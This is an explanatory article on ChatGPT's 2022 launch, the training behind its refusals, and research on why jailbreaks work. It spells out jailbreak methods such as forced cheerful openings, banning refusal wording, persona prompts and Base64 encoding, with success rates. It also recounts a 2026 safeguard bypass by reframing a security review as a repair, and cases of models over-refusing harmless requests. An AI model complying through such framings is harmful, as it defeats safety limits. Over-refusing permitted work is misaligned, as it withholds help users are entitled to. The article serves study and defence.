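# ChatGPT's November 2022 launch and the early breaking of its trained refusals

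## What OpenAI released on 30 November 2022 and why so many people used it

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. OpenAI, an artificial-intelligence company in San Francisco, opened it to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free web page. It could write essays, recipes and computer code, and hold a conversation over many turns. OpenAI had trained it to decline requests the company considered inappropriate, but within a day users had found ways to word requests that got round this training.

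OpenAI played down the launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called ChatGPT "an early demo" and "very much a research release" in launch-day posts that Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, reproduced on the launch's third anniversary.

### The models behind the chatbot

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes which words are likely to follow. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers run a vast amount of human writing through the network and adjust the numbers slightly whenever its prediction is off. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) describes the result as a map of how likely words are to appear next to one another in a given context. To produce text, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has about 175 billion of these numbers.

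A model at this stage only continues text. Someone who types in a question may get an answer or five more questions, because questions on the web often come in lists. Developers usually fix this with fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples or ratings they choose, which changes how the model responds without rebuilding it from scratch. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the first stage imitates raw content from the web, while the later one aims at the narrower behaviour of a helpful assistant and optimizes for output that people like and find useful.

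*Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* dates the GPT-2 models to 2019 and the GPT-3 models to 2020. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, came in January 2022. The GPT-3.5 series finished training early that year, and ChatGPT is a fine-tuned model from that series. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT. Both were trained in nearly the same way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rank higher. The main difference was the data. For ChatGPT, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples, recast as dialogue.

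### Ability, usability and access

People who call the launch a breakthrough may mean that the model could do more than its predecessors, that it took less skill to get good work out of it, or just that far more people could use it. These changes happened at different times.

OpenAI's models became more capable with GPT-3 and again with the GPT-3.5 series, months before ChatGPT appeared. They became readier to follow plain instructions with InstructGPT and then with the fine-tuning of late 2022. Access to them barely changed until 30 November, when it widened all at once. Before then, OpenAI offered its text models through an application programming interface (API), which lets programmers send text to a model from their own software. This was a small business, and the company's projected revenue for 2022 was just under $30 million, according to documents that Kahn saw.

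Schulman made much the same distinction in March 2023, when he and three colleagues talked to a journalist about the launch. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) reported that he saw little difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and the earlier models on standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. In his view, the difference was that people could access and use ChatGPT more easily. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what their users want, added that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year.

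On launch day, VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* also covered text-davinci-003, a new model for programmers in OpenAI's API. It too was trained with RLHF, and it handled complex instructions better and wrote better long answers. AIwire (2022) stated that ChatGPT was based on text-davinci-003, but OpenAI described the parent model only as "a model in the GPT‑3.5 series", which is the safer claim to rely on. Either way, a programmer with an account could have used something close to ChatGPT's ability that same week without the chat page.

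Leike's "almost a year" is a slight overstatement, because it fits the basic models but not everything users met in November. The model text-davinci-003 was itself new, and OpenAI had tuned its predecessor, text-davinci-002, without reinforcement learning, using only human demonstrations and model outputs that scored well. A programmer in the summer of 2022 therefore had most of the ability, but in a model that needed more prompting. A speaker on The OpenAI Podcast's *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* described the change the same way, saying that the test scores were the same and that the new interface meant people did not have to prompt as much.

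Schulman gave no scores, and his claim was only about benchmarks. People who run benchmarks usually know how to word a question so that the model does its best. Beginners don't, and if a new model makes careful wording less necessary, benchmark scores won't show it. His claim is therefore consistent with the remark by Liam Fedus, another scientist Heaven interviewed, that the conversational data had a big positive impact. ChatGPT's gain in ability over the models already on sale was smaller than GPT-4's later gain over GPT-3.5. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) places GPT-4 in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%.

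That leaves ease of use and free access as the likely reasons so many people used ChatGPT. Both came with the launch, so their effects can't be separated by looking at the launch alone. Small groups had tested the chatbot for months beforehand, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that they had not taken to it as the company hoped because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. Fedus and Schulman remembered the trial more warmly. If Brockman's memory is right, pleasant dialogue was not enough to draw people in. Unlike the testers, the public had a stream of other people's examples to look at. Schulman recalled a Twitter feed filling up with ChatGPT screenshots in the days after release. Leike told Heaven that the team did not know what was driving the spread.

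### How many people came

OpenAI's staff underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. Willison (2023) quotes an account in The Atlantic of employees betting on how many people would use the tool in its first week, with a highest guess of 100,000. According to a review of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* in The Irish Times (2025), OpenAI's engineers set up the servers for 100,000 people at once and thought this more than enough. The servers began to crash as people in one country after another woke up to the news. One employee recalled on the OpenAI podcast wondering on the first day whether the dashboard was broken, suspecting on the second that this was a local craze among Japanese Reddit users, and expecting on the third that interest would die off.

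Brockman announced that ChatGPT had reached one million users within five days, ten times the highest bet and in less than the week allotted. This is the most reliable of the early figures because it comes from OpenAI, which held the records, but it counts people who tried ChatGPT, not how many came back in the second week. Herald Business' *OpenAI reaches 1 billion users* (2026) calls them sign-ups, which is probably the right word.

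The more famous figure, 100 million users after two months, is weaker because it did not come from OpenAI. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) attributed it to "some estimates", and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) traces it to the bank UBS, as an estimate of monthly users in January 2023. Later writers, including the Irish Times reviewer, have tended to repeat it as fact. Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW*, from early 2023, estimated "5 million-plus", so two outside estimates from the same few weeks differ by a factor of about twenty. Heaven wrote in March of "tens of millions of users", perhaps the most that anyone outside the company could responsibly have claimed. The first count of 100 million in OpenAI's own series dates from November 2023 and covers weekly users, a stricter measure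 than monthly users.

By December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over 100 million consumers and businesses were paying customers, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by IT之家. OpenAI is again the only source. *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (2026), from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, warns against comparing such figures with those of Google or Meta, which count monthly users.

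OpenAI paid for all this access. Altman put the computing cost at "single-digit cents" per interaction, and Kahn estimated from this that the bill was many millions of dollars a month. Forbes found that the company was diverting traffic to the supercomputer it used to train its models, taking capacity from work on GPT-4, and was still turning users away.

### What the launch post promised and admitted

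In its post, OpenAI said the dialogue format would let ChatGPT answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge incorrect premises and "reject inappropriate requests". In an example of challenging a premise, someone asks about the time Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replies that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT points out that he died in 1506, then proposes to pretend that he did come and describes his likely surprise. OpenAI picked the example, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT responded this way, but it shows the two habits that mattered most in the following days, objecting to a request and playing along with a fiction.

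OpenAI's post acknowledged several limitations. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, but training it to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. It was wordy, partly because the trainers had preferred longer answers, and it tended to guess what a vague question meant instead of asking. It was also sensitive to wording, and might claim not to know the answer to a question but answer a slight rephrasing correctly. OpenAI presented this as a reliability problem, though a model whose answers depend on phrasing may well refuse one phrasing of a request and comply with another.

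OpenAI warned in its launch post that, despite its efforts to make the model refuse harmful requests, ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions or exhibit biased behavior". The company also ran a moderation filter, a separate classifier that warns about or blocks certain kinds of unsafe text, and expected it to miss some unsafe text and flag some harmless text.

OpenAI let users report bad outputs and filter errors through the page, and ran a feedback contest that offered up to $500 in API credits. It was particularly interested in "harmful outputs that could occur in real-world, non-adversarial conditions", meaning harm to people using the chatbot in good faith. It also asked for reports that would uncover new risks, so people trying to break the model could contribute, although they were not its first concern. Their screenshots soon drew attention.

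The release was part of a policy that OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps, watching how people use them, and applying the lessons to the next release. In the post, OpenAI presented ChatGPT as the latest such step and said that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, its model for writing code, had shaped the safeguards. It also claimed that RLHF had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful output, but gave no figures. A few months later, Leike defended the policy by saying that it is very hard to foresee everything that happens when a system is used in the real world. That is a reasonable argument for learning from use, but a less complete one for learning from everybody's use at once. Kahn mentions critics who thought the public release was itself dangerous.

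### Testing and staffing before release

The decision to release ChatGPT was close and came fairly late. OpenAI had about 300 employees, and it thanked almost ninety people in its launch post. It had begun work on the chatbot in early 2022. When testers were lukewarm, the company tried building specialist chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data and returned to the general one in November. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes, in a passage Willison quotes. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC that the executives had spent an entire meeting on whether to release it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*. Some of the team wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development, according to the retrospective on techyes (2024). OpenAI also had a warning from Galactica, a model from Facebook's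 parent company that had just gone offline after generating false research.

Almost everything known about the safety testing comes from Heaven's interviews. Leike described extra red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its faults, in which "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model". Outside groups did the same, and trusted users had early access. Schulman worried most about the model making up facts. The team released the model after checking that it seemed somewhat more factual and safer than other models "according to our limited evaluations". The launch post contains no results from these tests, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the testers tried to break the model or how often they succeeded.

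"Everybody" may also be an overstatement. The Atlantic's reporters found that many employees who had no direct part in the launch, including some in safety roles, did not realize it had happened. The two accounts can both be true if staff attacked the model at some point in the autumn and only a few of them knew the release date. But together they suggest that OpenAI did not require its safety staff to be ready on launch day.

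Heaven reports that the team did nothing different to prepare this release, because they thought the bar they had set for earlier models was high enough. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, explained that testers did find unwanted outputs, but GPT-3.5 produced all of those too and had been available for months without disaster. The comparison is fair for ability, since ChatGPT was only a small step forward, but it leaves out access. A fault that a few programmers might stumble on through a paid interface becomes a different problem when a million people can look for it in the same week, and the betting pool suggests that few people at OpenAI expected that many users.

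Leike and Agarwal later said they had known before the release that users could trick the model out of its refusals. They saw the refusals as an improvement that had taken almost no extra work. Agarwal said the model "just automatically learned refusal behavior" from its training on human preferences.

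## How preference training produces a refusal

A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request that its developer has ruled out. ChatGPT writes a refusal as it writes any other text, by picking one likely word after another, and the network contains no list of rules to check first. The automatically learned refusal that Agarwal described is a shift in probabilities: for some requests, training made the words of a polite refusal more likely than the words of an answer.

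OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT lists the stages of this training but omits the dataset sizes and the rules for the people who judged the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the same stages in detail for InstructGPT, so it is the best guide to what OpenAI probably did with ChatGPT.

### Demonstrations and rankings

In the first stage, the model learns to imitate answers written by people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and some from customers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to reproduce those answers. For ChatGPT, trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's lines and could see a model's suggestions as they wrote. One of the team told Heaven in the MIT Technology Review interviews that when a user asks the assistant for something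 it is not supposed to do, "it has to write a refusal message". Trainers presumably wrote some of those messages, so the refusals were probably less automatic than Agarwal's phrase suggests.

Next, OpenAI picked a message the chatbot had written in conversation with a trainer, sampled several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 judgements that one answer beats another. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and to save money OpenAI usually had only one person judge each comparison.

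### A score for every answer

A reward model is a second network, which learns from the rankings to score answers and so steers the reinforcement learning. OpenAI built InstructGPT's from a smaller version of GPT-3, replacing the part that outputs words with one that outputs a single number. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The gap between two scores then serves as a prediction of which answer a person would prefer:

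P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores predict that people will choose each answer half the time. A gap of 2 predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, and a gap of 0.5 predicts 62%. Training adjusts the network to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all the pairs.

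The formula has no separate term for harm, so the score combines usefulness, accuracy, tone and danger in one number. A refusal scores higher than a compliant answer only if labellers tended to rank refusals higher for similar requests. The score also only roughly approximates human judgement. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers whose rankings were not used in training, the models predicted about 70% of the choices correctly.

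### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for drifting

In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) nudges the language model towards higher scores. Without a brake, this tends to go wrong, because a language model under enough pressure will find strange text that scores well without being any good. OpenAI's brake was a penalty for drifting away from the model that the demonstrations had produced. In simplified form, training maximizes

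E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model. E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the answers that π writes. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is the average, over answers from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets the price of drifting. (InstructGPT's full objective had one more term, which kept the model good at predicting ordinary text.)

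The best possible π for this objective has a simple form. For a single prompt, rewrite r as β·log exp(r/β) and combine the logarithms. The objective turns into a constant minus β times the divergence between π and the distribution

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match, so this is the optimum. The ideal outcome of the training is the starting model with every answer reweighted according to its score. An answer that was possible before training remains possible, however badly it scores.

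### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose the starting model complies with a certain harmful request 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. The reward model scores refusing 2 points higher than complying, and β is 0.5. The odds of a refusal start at 1 to 9. Training multiplies them by exp(2/0.5), or about 54.6, which raises them to about 6 to 1. The model now refuses about 86% of the time.

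Now someone puts the same request in a framing that the labellers seldom or never saw. The reward model still scores the refusal higher, but the gap falls to 0.5. The multiplier shrinks to exp(0.5/0.5), about 2.7, and the model refuses only about 23% of the time. A gap of 0.5 still predicts that most people would prefer the refusal, but it is too small to overcome the starting model's strong tendency to comply.

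Repeating a request also raises the chance of getting a compliant answer. At the first setting, where the model refuses 86% of the time, the chance of five refusals in five independent tries is 0.86 to the fifth power, or about 47%, so the chance of at least one compliant answer is about 53%. This assumes that the 86% applies to this one request. If it were an average over many requests, some of which the model always refused, retrying would help the user less. OpenAI's launch post lists sensitivity to "attempting the same prompt multiple times" among ChatGPT's limitations.

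In real training, PPO only approximates the formula's optimum, and it works on a limited set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT). The model gets no direct training on framings that nobody thought of, so its response to them depends on how the network generalizes. InstructGPT's β was also far smaller than the example's, at 0.02. In the formula, a value that low would make the model refuse almost always when refusal scored 0.5 higher than compliance, and comply almost always if an odd framing reversed that gap. The example shows the direction of the effects, but its percentages aren't estimates for ChatGPT.

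*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses abilities it already has, so safety training makes harmful text less likely without removing the ability to write it. The paper extends this claim to refusals by analogy from studies of how models learn to reason. But the reweighting formula supports the same view for any behaviour with a finite score.

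### What the labellers were told

If refusals depend on rankings, they also depend on the instructions given to the people doing the ranking. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labellers partly for their ability to spot sensitive and harmful text. While they produced the training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

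Ouyang and colleagues let InstructGPT carry out harmful requests and left refusals to later work, because whether a text is harmful depends on how it is used. Someone might, for instance, want offensive sentences as data for a program that detects them. The researchers also thought that different applications would need different refusals, and that developers should be able to adjust these without retraining the model. They wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation was that the models, in most cases, followed the user's instruction even when that could do harm.

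A test of toxic language shows how far the obedience went. The researchers gave the models 5,000 sentence openings to complete, under three different instructions, and had an automatic classifier score the completions for toxicity. These are the average scores for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, where higher means more toxic:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | After demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
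|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the instruction asked for respect, about the same when there was no instruction, and much more toxic when the instruction asked for abuse. So the training made the model better at following instructions, whether they asked for respect or abuse. The model trained only on demonstrations (middle column) was less toxic than GPT-3 even under the offensive instruction. The sharp rise came with reinforcement learning on rankings that put helpfulness first, which suggests that the change happened at that stage. The demonstration-only model's low toxicity may be misleading, however, because human raters found that its completions fitted their openings less well. Ouyang and colleagues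 suspected that it was producing very short or broken text, which would also score as harmless.

OpenAI added refusals to this training method at some point before November 2022. But the model's training also rewarded it for going along with the user, a conflict that later researchers called competing objectives. Refusals also might not carry over to new kinds of input as well as obedience did. InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, even though over 96% of its training data was in English. If refusals carry over less well, the resulting gap is known as mismatched generalization.

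Preference training can also lead to over-refusal, which means declining a request that the developer's own rules allow, as Ouyang and colleagues foresaw. A reward model generalises from similar examples, so if labellers consistently prefer refusals when people ask how to poison someone, it may also score refusals higher when a parent asks which cleaning products are poisonous. Raising the reward for refusals makes both kinds more common, which fits the excessive caution that OpenAI admitted in its launch post.

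### The moderation filter

Besides training ChatGPT to refuse, OpenAI ran a moderation filter alongside it. The filter came from the Moderation API, a service that OpenAI also offered to programmers. Such a filter only estimates whether a piece of text, from the user or the model, belongs to one of several unsafe categories. The software around the chatbot then determines what to do with the text.

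Because the filter is separate from the model, OpenAI could change it without retraining ChatGPT, and a prompt that gets the chatbot to comply doesn't by itself change how the filter classifies the answer. But the filter classifies the text it receives, so it may miss harmful material in unusual wording. In the invented example, the model complies 14% of the time. If the filter blocked half of those answers at random, an answer would get through 7% of the time. In practice, the two systems' errors are unlikely to be independent, because a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the filter.

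When the filter only warned about a text, the user could still read it. OpenAI published no error rates for the filter at launch.

### What refusal training changes inside a model

Outside researchers cannot inspect ChatGPT's weights, so they have looked for the effects of refusal training in open models, whose weights anyone can download. The general findings probably apply to ChatGPT too, since the training methods are similar, but no one has checked them on the November 2022 model.

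Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the training mostly changes how an answer begins. A token is a word or piece of a word. On 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, opened with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology 96.1% of the time. The base model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but when the researchers supplied the first few words of a refusal for it to continue, the share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Google's Gemma, the share fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

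The base model had been trained on enough human text to continue a refusal once one had started, so preference training could make a model look safe just by making the opening words of a refusal more likely. Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models at each position in a harmful answer. The models diverged widely over the first few tokens and only slightly after that, which suggests that training did work this way. If something gets the model past its usual opening, training does much less to prevent the rest of the harmful answer.

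Qi and colleagues point to the data to explain why training mainly affects the opening of an answer. People who write demonstrations don't begin a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores answers written by the model being trained. Once those nearly always begin with a refusal, training rarely reaches the middle of a harmful answer and so can't penalize it. Two later papers add reasons from the mathematics of training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive stronger corrections under all the common training methods because everything after them depends on them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) assumes that the opening is well trained and derives from this that the training signal for the rest of a refusal is weak, because those words are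 already likely after "I cannot".

Qi and colleagues tried a remedy that these explanations suggest. They trained the Llama 2 chat model further on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer begins and then turns into a refusal. When they supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the original model went on to produce harmful text 51.5% of the time and the retrained model 2.9%. The retrained model lost little of its general usefulness. The improvement was smaller against strings of characters that a computer search had optimized to break the model, where the rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same set of instructions. So shallow training accounts for a good part of that model's weakness, but not all of it.

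The finding still held for much of the field in 2026. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the safety training of current models as shallow, and proposes that a model first write an assessment of the request and commit to a decision. This spreads the effect of training over the assessment. It also makes the decision a point of control, and overwriting it made the replies safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) kept the ordinary format but trained in stages, and reports about three times as much total suppression of unsafe text as a standard method, including well into the answer. Depth therefore seems to depend on the training recipe, and developers can change it.

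"Shallow" also describes a model's output better than its internal processing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harmfulness in a network's internal state become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. They are clearest when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and measure the internal state at that point. The network can keep writing the harmful answer even when its internal state contains these signs.

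Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined that internal state in 13 open chat models. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers compared these points for harmful and harmless instructions and found, in each model, one direction closely tied to refusing. Erasing the component along that direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding to it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

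That is strong evidence, because the researchers intervened on the models rather than just observing a correlation. But the effect of removing the direction evidently depends on the context. In the researchers' own tests of the smallest Llama 2 model, removing it led to harmful answers in 79.9% of cases when the model ran without its standard hidden instructions, and in only 22.6% when those instructions were present.

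In later work, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that can control refusal and that interact with one another. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes their result as whole families of such directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks some ability, and found a different direction for each. Yet pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all refusals, with further features for each kind that shape how the model phrases them. In this account, Arditi's single direction approximates the shared core.

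*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) is the revision most relevant to jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get an answer the model would refuse if asked directly. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction that tracks whether a request is harmful from one that tracks whether the model will refuse it. Pushing the model along either direction could make it refuse harmless requests, but the two pushes had opposite effects in a task designed to tell the directions apart. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the network still represents the request as harmful.

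## What a jailbreak is and two reasons one works

Four days after ChatGPT's launch, *A new AI game* (Willison, 2022) described a game of jailbreaking the chatbot. The player asks ChatGPT for ideas for crimes, and it declines. The player then has to get them anyway by rephrasing the request.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack more exactly. Given a request, P, for something the developer trained the model to avoid, the attacker submits a modified prompt, P′, to get a response that is on topic for P. The attacker can type into the chat and read the replies, but can't see the network's weights, change the developer's instructions or alter earlier messages. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P and fails if it refuses P′. The paper counts any other response as unclear, such as a recipe for a bath bomb when the request was for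 a bomb.

A prompt counts as a jailbreak only if the developer's rules forbid the answer and the model refuses the plain request. If the model answers the plain request, its training has failed without any trick. If the rules allow the answer, the refusal is an over-refusal, and a user who rewords the question is correcting a mistake.

### What the word does not cover

Prompt injection uses untrusted text to override the instructions of an application built on a model. Suppose a company sells a program that summarizes e-mail. It joins the company's instructions to the text of each message and sends both to a model. A stranger can put their own instructions in an e-mail, and the model may follow them. Willison called jailbreaking "subtly different" from prompt injection, which targets systems that work by "gluing trusted and untrusted prompts together".

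Jailbreaks and prompt injections also tend to hurt different people. In a jailbreak, the user is working against the developer's rules, while in a prompt injection, the user may be the victim. The injected text need not contain a request that a model would normally refuse. For example, forwarding an e-mail is harmless when the user requests it but can be harmful when a stranger does.

Many chatbots also have a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the developer places before the conversation. Getting a chatbot to recite them is a jailbreak only if the developer has trained it to keep them secret. Anthropic, the OpenAI competitor that makes Claude, publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop people from extracting them.

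A chatbot may list the steps for making a weapon and get them wrong. Wei and colleagues counted such an answer as a success for the attacker, because they were studying whether an attack could get past the model's refusal. They did not score accuracy, though they thought the answers often looked accurate. Their success rates are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the answers were.

Anthropic has used "jailbreak" in a narrower and a wider sense. In June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken its new Claude Fable 5 model, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that the company said this was not a real jailbreak. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the company said that a true jailbreak must meaningfully help with high-risk activities. But the severity scale Anthropic later drafted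 includes a level zero for jailbreaks that add nothing to what an attacker can already do. The wider sense is more useful because it includes jailbreaks that work but do no harm.

### A novelist and a locksmith

A novelist asks for a scene in which a chemist poisons a rival. If the developer's rules allow murder in fiction, the scene is not a jailbreak, even if the model needs some coaxing to write it. If the chemist explains a working method in enough detail for a reader to follow, the scene is a set of instructions presented as fiction. One way to tell is to remove the story and see whether what remains would answer a request that the model refuses. A sincere novelist might get such a passage by accident, and the safeguard would still have failed even though the novelist attacked nothing.

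When a locksmith asks how to open a particular lock, the model can't check who is asking. If the rules allow anyone to have the explanation, mentioning the trade corrects an over-refusal. If the rules forbid it to everyone, persuading the model to give it is a jailbreak, even if the locksmith is honest. A rule that allows it only for professionals is hard to apply, because a burglar can claim to be a locksmith. Anthropic has this problem with penetration testing, in which specialists break into systems with the owner's permission. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block this work until the company has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

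### The June 2026 dispute over Claude

A security engineer and an intruder starting an attack both want to find a flaw in the code. In June 2026, this overlap led the US government to restrict two commercial models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against hacking, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it on 11 June. The next day the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government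 lifted the controls on 30 June.

The most detailed account of the experiment is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the firm's founder, Katie Moussouris. Anthropic had shown her the researchers' report, and she believed no other outside expert had read it. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. It refused to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris denied that this was a bypass. She argued that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and that no one could remove that ability without making the model worse at repairs.

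Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This code may be one of the scripts Moussouris describes, since trying the attack is a natural way to test a repair. Herrera and Nolan report that officials maintained the technique unlocked dangerous capabilities. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness."

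Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result. An open letter from security specialists also claimed that other models could do the same, and argued that the technique only enabled secure code review. SC Media counted 126 signatures, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) soon afterwards reported nearly 150. But Moussouris, who signed the letter, said the other signatories had not read the researchers' report, so the letter is better evidence of what defenders need than of what Fable 5 did.

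Whether this was a jailbreak depends on which output is meant. Under the rules Anthropic published after the dispute, repairing known flaws is benign, so refusing to do it would be an over-refusal. Finding flaws that other models can also find is low-risk, but Anthropic blocks much of it as a "safety margin", to be surer of catching worse requests. Getting that help by asking for repairs bypasses a block, and Anthropic called it a minor jailbreak. The exploit demonstration comes closest to a full jailbreak because the rules block the automatic generation of exploits, though an attacker could have got the same code from a weaker model.

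So Moussouris is really objecting to where Anthropic had drawn the line. She was at least partly right about the drawbacks of enforcing it. The classifier Anthropic trained in response blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

### Competing objectives

In his December 2022 post, Willison guessed that no one could fix these workarounds, because a model that only predicts the next word can't learn to never list crimes. Wei and colleagues were more specific. They proposed two causes and tested each by using it to design new attacks.

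One reason a jailbreak works is competing objectives, meaning that refusing can conflict with the training's other aims of following instructions and predicting text. An attacker can word a request so that refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction or writing very improbable text.

One attack of this type tells the model to begin its answer by cheerfully agreeing. The model obeys because the instruction looks harmless and training has penalized it for refusing harmless instructions. People seldom write an enthusiastic yes and then refuse, so after agreeing, the model is more likely to answer than refuse. Another attack forbids apologies, disclaimers and other common wording of refusals, which makes the model more likely to start answering. Persona prompts, which ask the model to speak as a character without its restrictions, exploit the same conflict with long instructions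 for playing the part.

Wei and colleagues also tested versions of the attacks with the key instruction changed. The rates in *Jailbroken* imply that, of 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to 7 with the cheerful opening and 2 with a plain greeting in its place. It gave forbidden answers to 8 when the rules forbade the wording of refusals, and to none when those rules were reversed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the content of the added instructions mattered.

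### Mismatched generalization

The other cause is mismatched generalization. Refusal training uses a smaller and less varied set of text than the training that taught the model language, so a request may be in a form that only the earlier training covered. The model may then understand the request and answer it instead of refusing.

The main example is a request written in Base64, a standard way of representing computer data as letters and digits. Large models had probably learned Base64 from their training text, but their refusal training probably contained no harmful requests written in it. Wei and colleagues used the same reasoning to build attacks from other disguises, unusual output formats and long runs of unrelated requests. They also asked for articles in the style of a website that refusal training was unlikely to have covered.

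### How often the attacks worked

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both from March 2023, and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3 from April. They took their 32 requests from the two companies' own red-teaming, so the developers had already used such examples in safety training. They judged the answers by hand. These are some of the shares of requests that got a forbidden answer:

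| Input | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Cheerful opening required | 22% | 0% |
| Wording of refusals forbidden | 25% | 16% |
| Request and answer in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
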